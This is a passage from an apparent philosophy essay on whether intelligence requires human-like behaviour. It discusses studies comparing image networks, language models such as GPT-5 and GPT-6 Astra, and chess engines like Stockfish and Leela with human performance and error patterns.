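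GPT-6 Astra's combination of strengths and weaknesses is an example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. Unlike the visitor from another planet, whose manners are baffling, a language model answers a greeting as we'd expect. Someone who judged Astra by conversation alone would probably guess that it could count mugs.

### Whether abler models become more like people

These comparisons describe particular systems at a single point in time. If human-like behaviour came with intelligence, models should also behave more like people as they improve. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of similarity.

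In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley and two colleagues argued that as networks got better at recognising images, they at first came to resemble the visual systems of humans and other primates more closely, but that the resemblance levelled off once they approached or passed human accuracy. On some measures it declined. This may be because the best networks use visual cues that primates don't.

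In one study, by contrast, a newer language model wrote more like people than its predecessor did. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people and language models to explain short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. They then trained a simple statistical program to tell the answers apart by features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. This method compares the texts directly, without relying on anyone's idea of how machines write. The program correctly told GPT-4's answers from people's 98.3% of the time, but the figure fell to 92.5% for its successor, GPT-5.

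Human judges did better than chance at spotting both models, but by a much smaller margin with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it did far better than the human judges, relying mainly on dense punctuation, repetition and the absence of typing errors. A machine can therefore pass for human because the judge misses clues in the text.

The change from 98.3% to 92.5% is small and comes from two models made by one company. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 became more human-like because it became more intelligent. GPT-4's answers stood out largely because they were long, and GPT-5's were closer in length to people's. A company can shorten a model's answers without improving its reasoning, as Jones and Bergen did with their instructions to GPT-4.5.

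Similarities in thinking would be more relevant than similarities in punctuation. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites several studies in which chatbots showed biases like those of people. But a bias is a kind of error, so a model that keeps improving should eventually lose it. If people make a certain mistake 30% of the time, a model that starts at 60% will become more like them as its error rate falls to 30%, and less like them as it falls further.

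*Humanity's First Exam* points to a practical limit on comparing AI errors with human ones. The exam's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was only 8 points less consistent on questions with pictures than on text, compared with 46 points for one older model. As a model nears a perfect score, it shows few weaknesses on that test, whether odd or human-like, so its pattern of errors becomes harder to compare with ours.

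The strongest versions of the chess engine Stockfish predict human moves better than its weaker versions do, even though they play at a level no person has reached. Similarity to human play therefore doesn't simply rise and then fall as chess engines improve. Making an engine stronger increases the similarity somewhat, but training a network on human games increases it much more.

### Learning from people

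Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so one can object that they aren't independent evidence about non-human intelligence. They may reason and converse as we do because they learned to from that writing. Chandra and colleagues found signs of this dependence in physics. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without internet access, including some that a person could hardly have started without looking up the notation. It seems to have memorised much of the research literature.

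The objection is strong against anyone who uses these models to argue that intelligence brings human-like behaviour with it. Intelligence doesn't explain why a child who grows up in Lyon speaks French instead of Finnish. If a language model tells jokes and apologises, it is most likely because the people it learned from do so. Such similarities are no more informative than those that two species inherited from a common ancestor.

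A language model learns from billions of human sentences, so it may resemble people because of its training. This weakens the evidence that ability and human likeness go together. But if the model still makes mistakes in different places from people, learning from human writing doesn't explain the difference. Such differences therefore remain evidence that a system can be capable without behaving like a person.

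A defender of the necessity claim could reply that GPT-6 Astra can do physics only because people did it first, so the intelligence belongs to them, as Block said of the wit in his lookup machine. But the model gave correct answers where the experts who set the problems had made mistakes, so it couldn't have copied those answers from them. Almost no human physicist could have worked out quantum mechanics alone either, and we don't usually say that their intelligence belongs to earlier physicists.

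A language model can't show that intelligence could arise without people, because it learns from human writing. The chess program Leela is better evidence. People designed the program and invented the game, but they gave it no examples of human play. It learned from the rules and from games against itself, and it became stronger than any person. However, it can only play chess. A system that acquired a broad range of abilities without learning from people would be much better evidence than either, but nobody has built one so far.

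### Whether the word applies

These results show that ability and human-like behaviour do not always vary together. Stockfish is better at chess than Maia and less like a human player, and how human GPT-4.5 seemed depended on its instructions. But refuting the claim that intelligence requires behaving like a person takes an example of something intelligent that does not behave like one. The experiments can show that a system behaves unlike a person, but we still have to decide whether what it does counts as intelligence.

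Someone who accepts the constitutive claim can therefore agree with every figure here and still say that Stockfish has only skill, and that GPT-6 Astra has knowledge and a talent for calculation but not intelligence. More chess games or physics problems would not prove them wrong. They would still have to explain what human-likeness would add. If they say it would help the system solve a wider range of problems, they are using problem-solving as the standard. If they say it would not change what the system could do, it is hard to see why people should care whether a machine is intelligent in that sense.

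Anyone who prefers a goal-achievement definition still has to choose the weights, in this case for physics and for pictures.

The usage of "intelligence" may change before philosophers agree on its meaning. Rapaport describes how a word for one kind of thing can come to name a wider class that includes it. "Computer" once meant a person, but by 1950 Turing was distinguishing "human computers" from "digital computers". Both counted as computers because both carried out calculations, and the machines didn't also have to get tired or make mistakes as people do.
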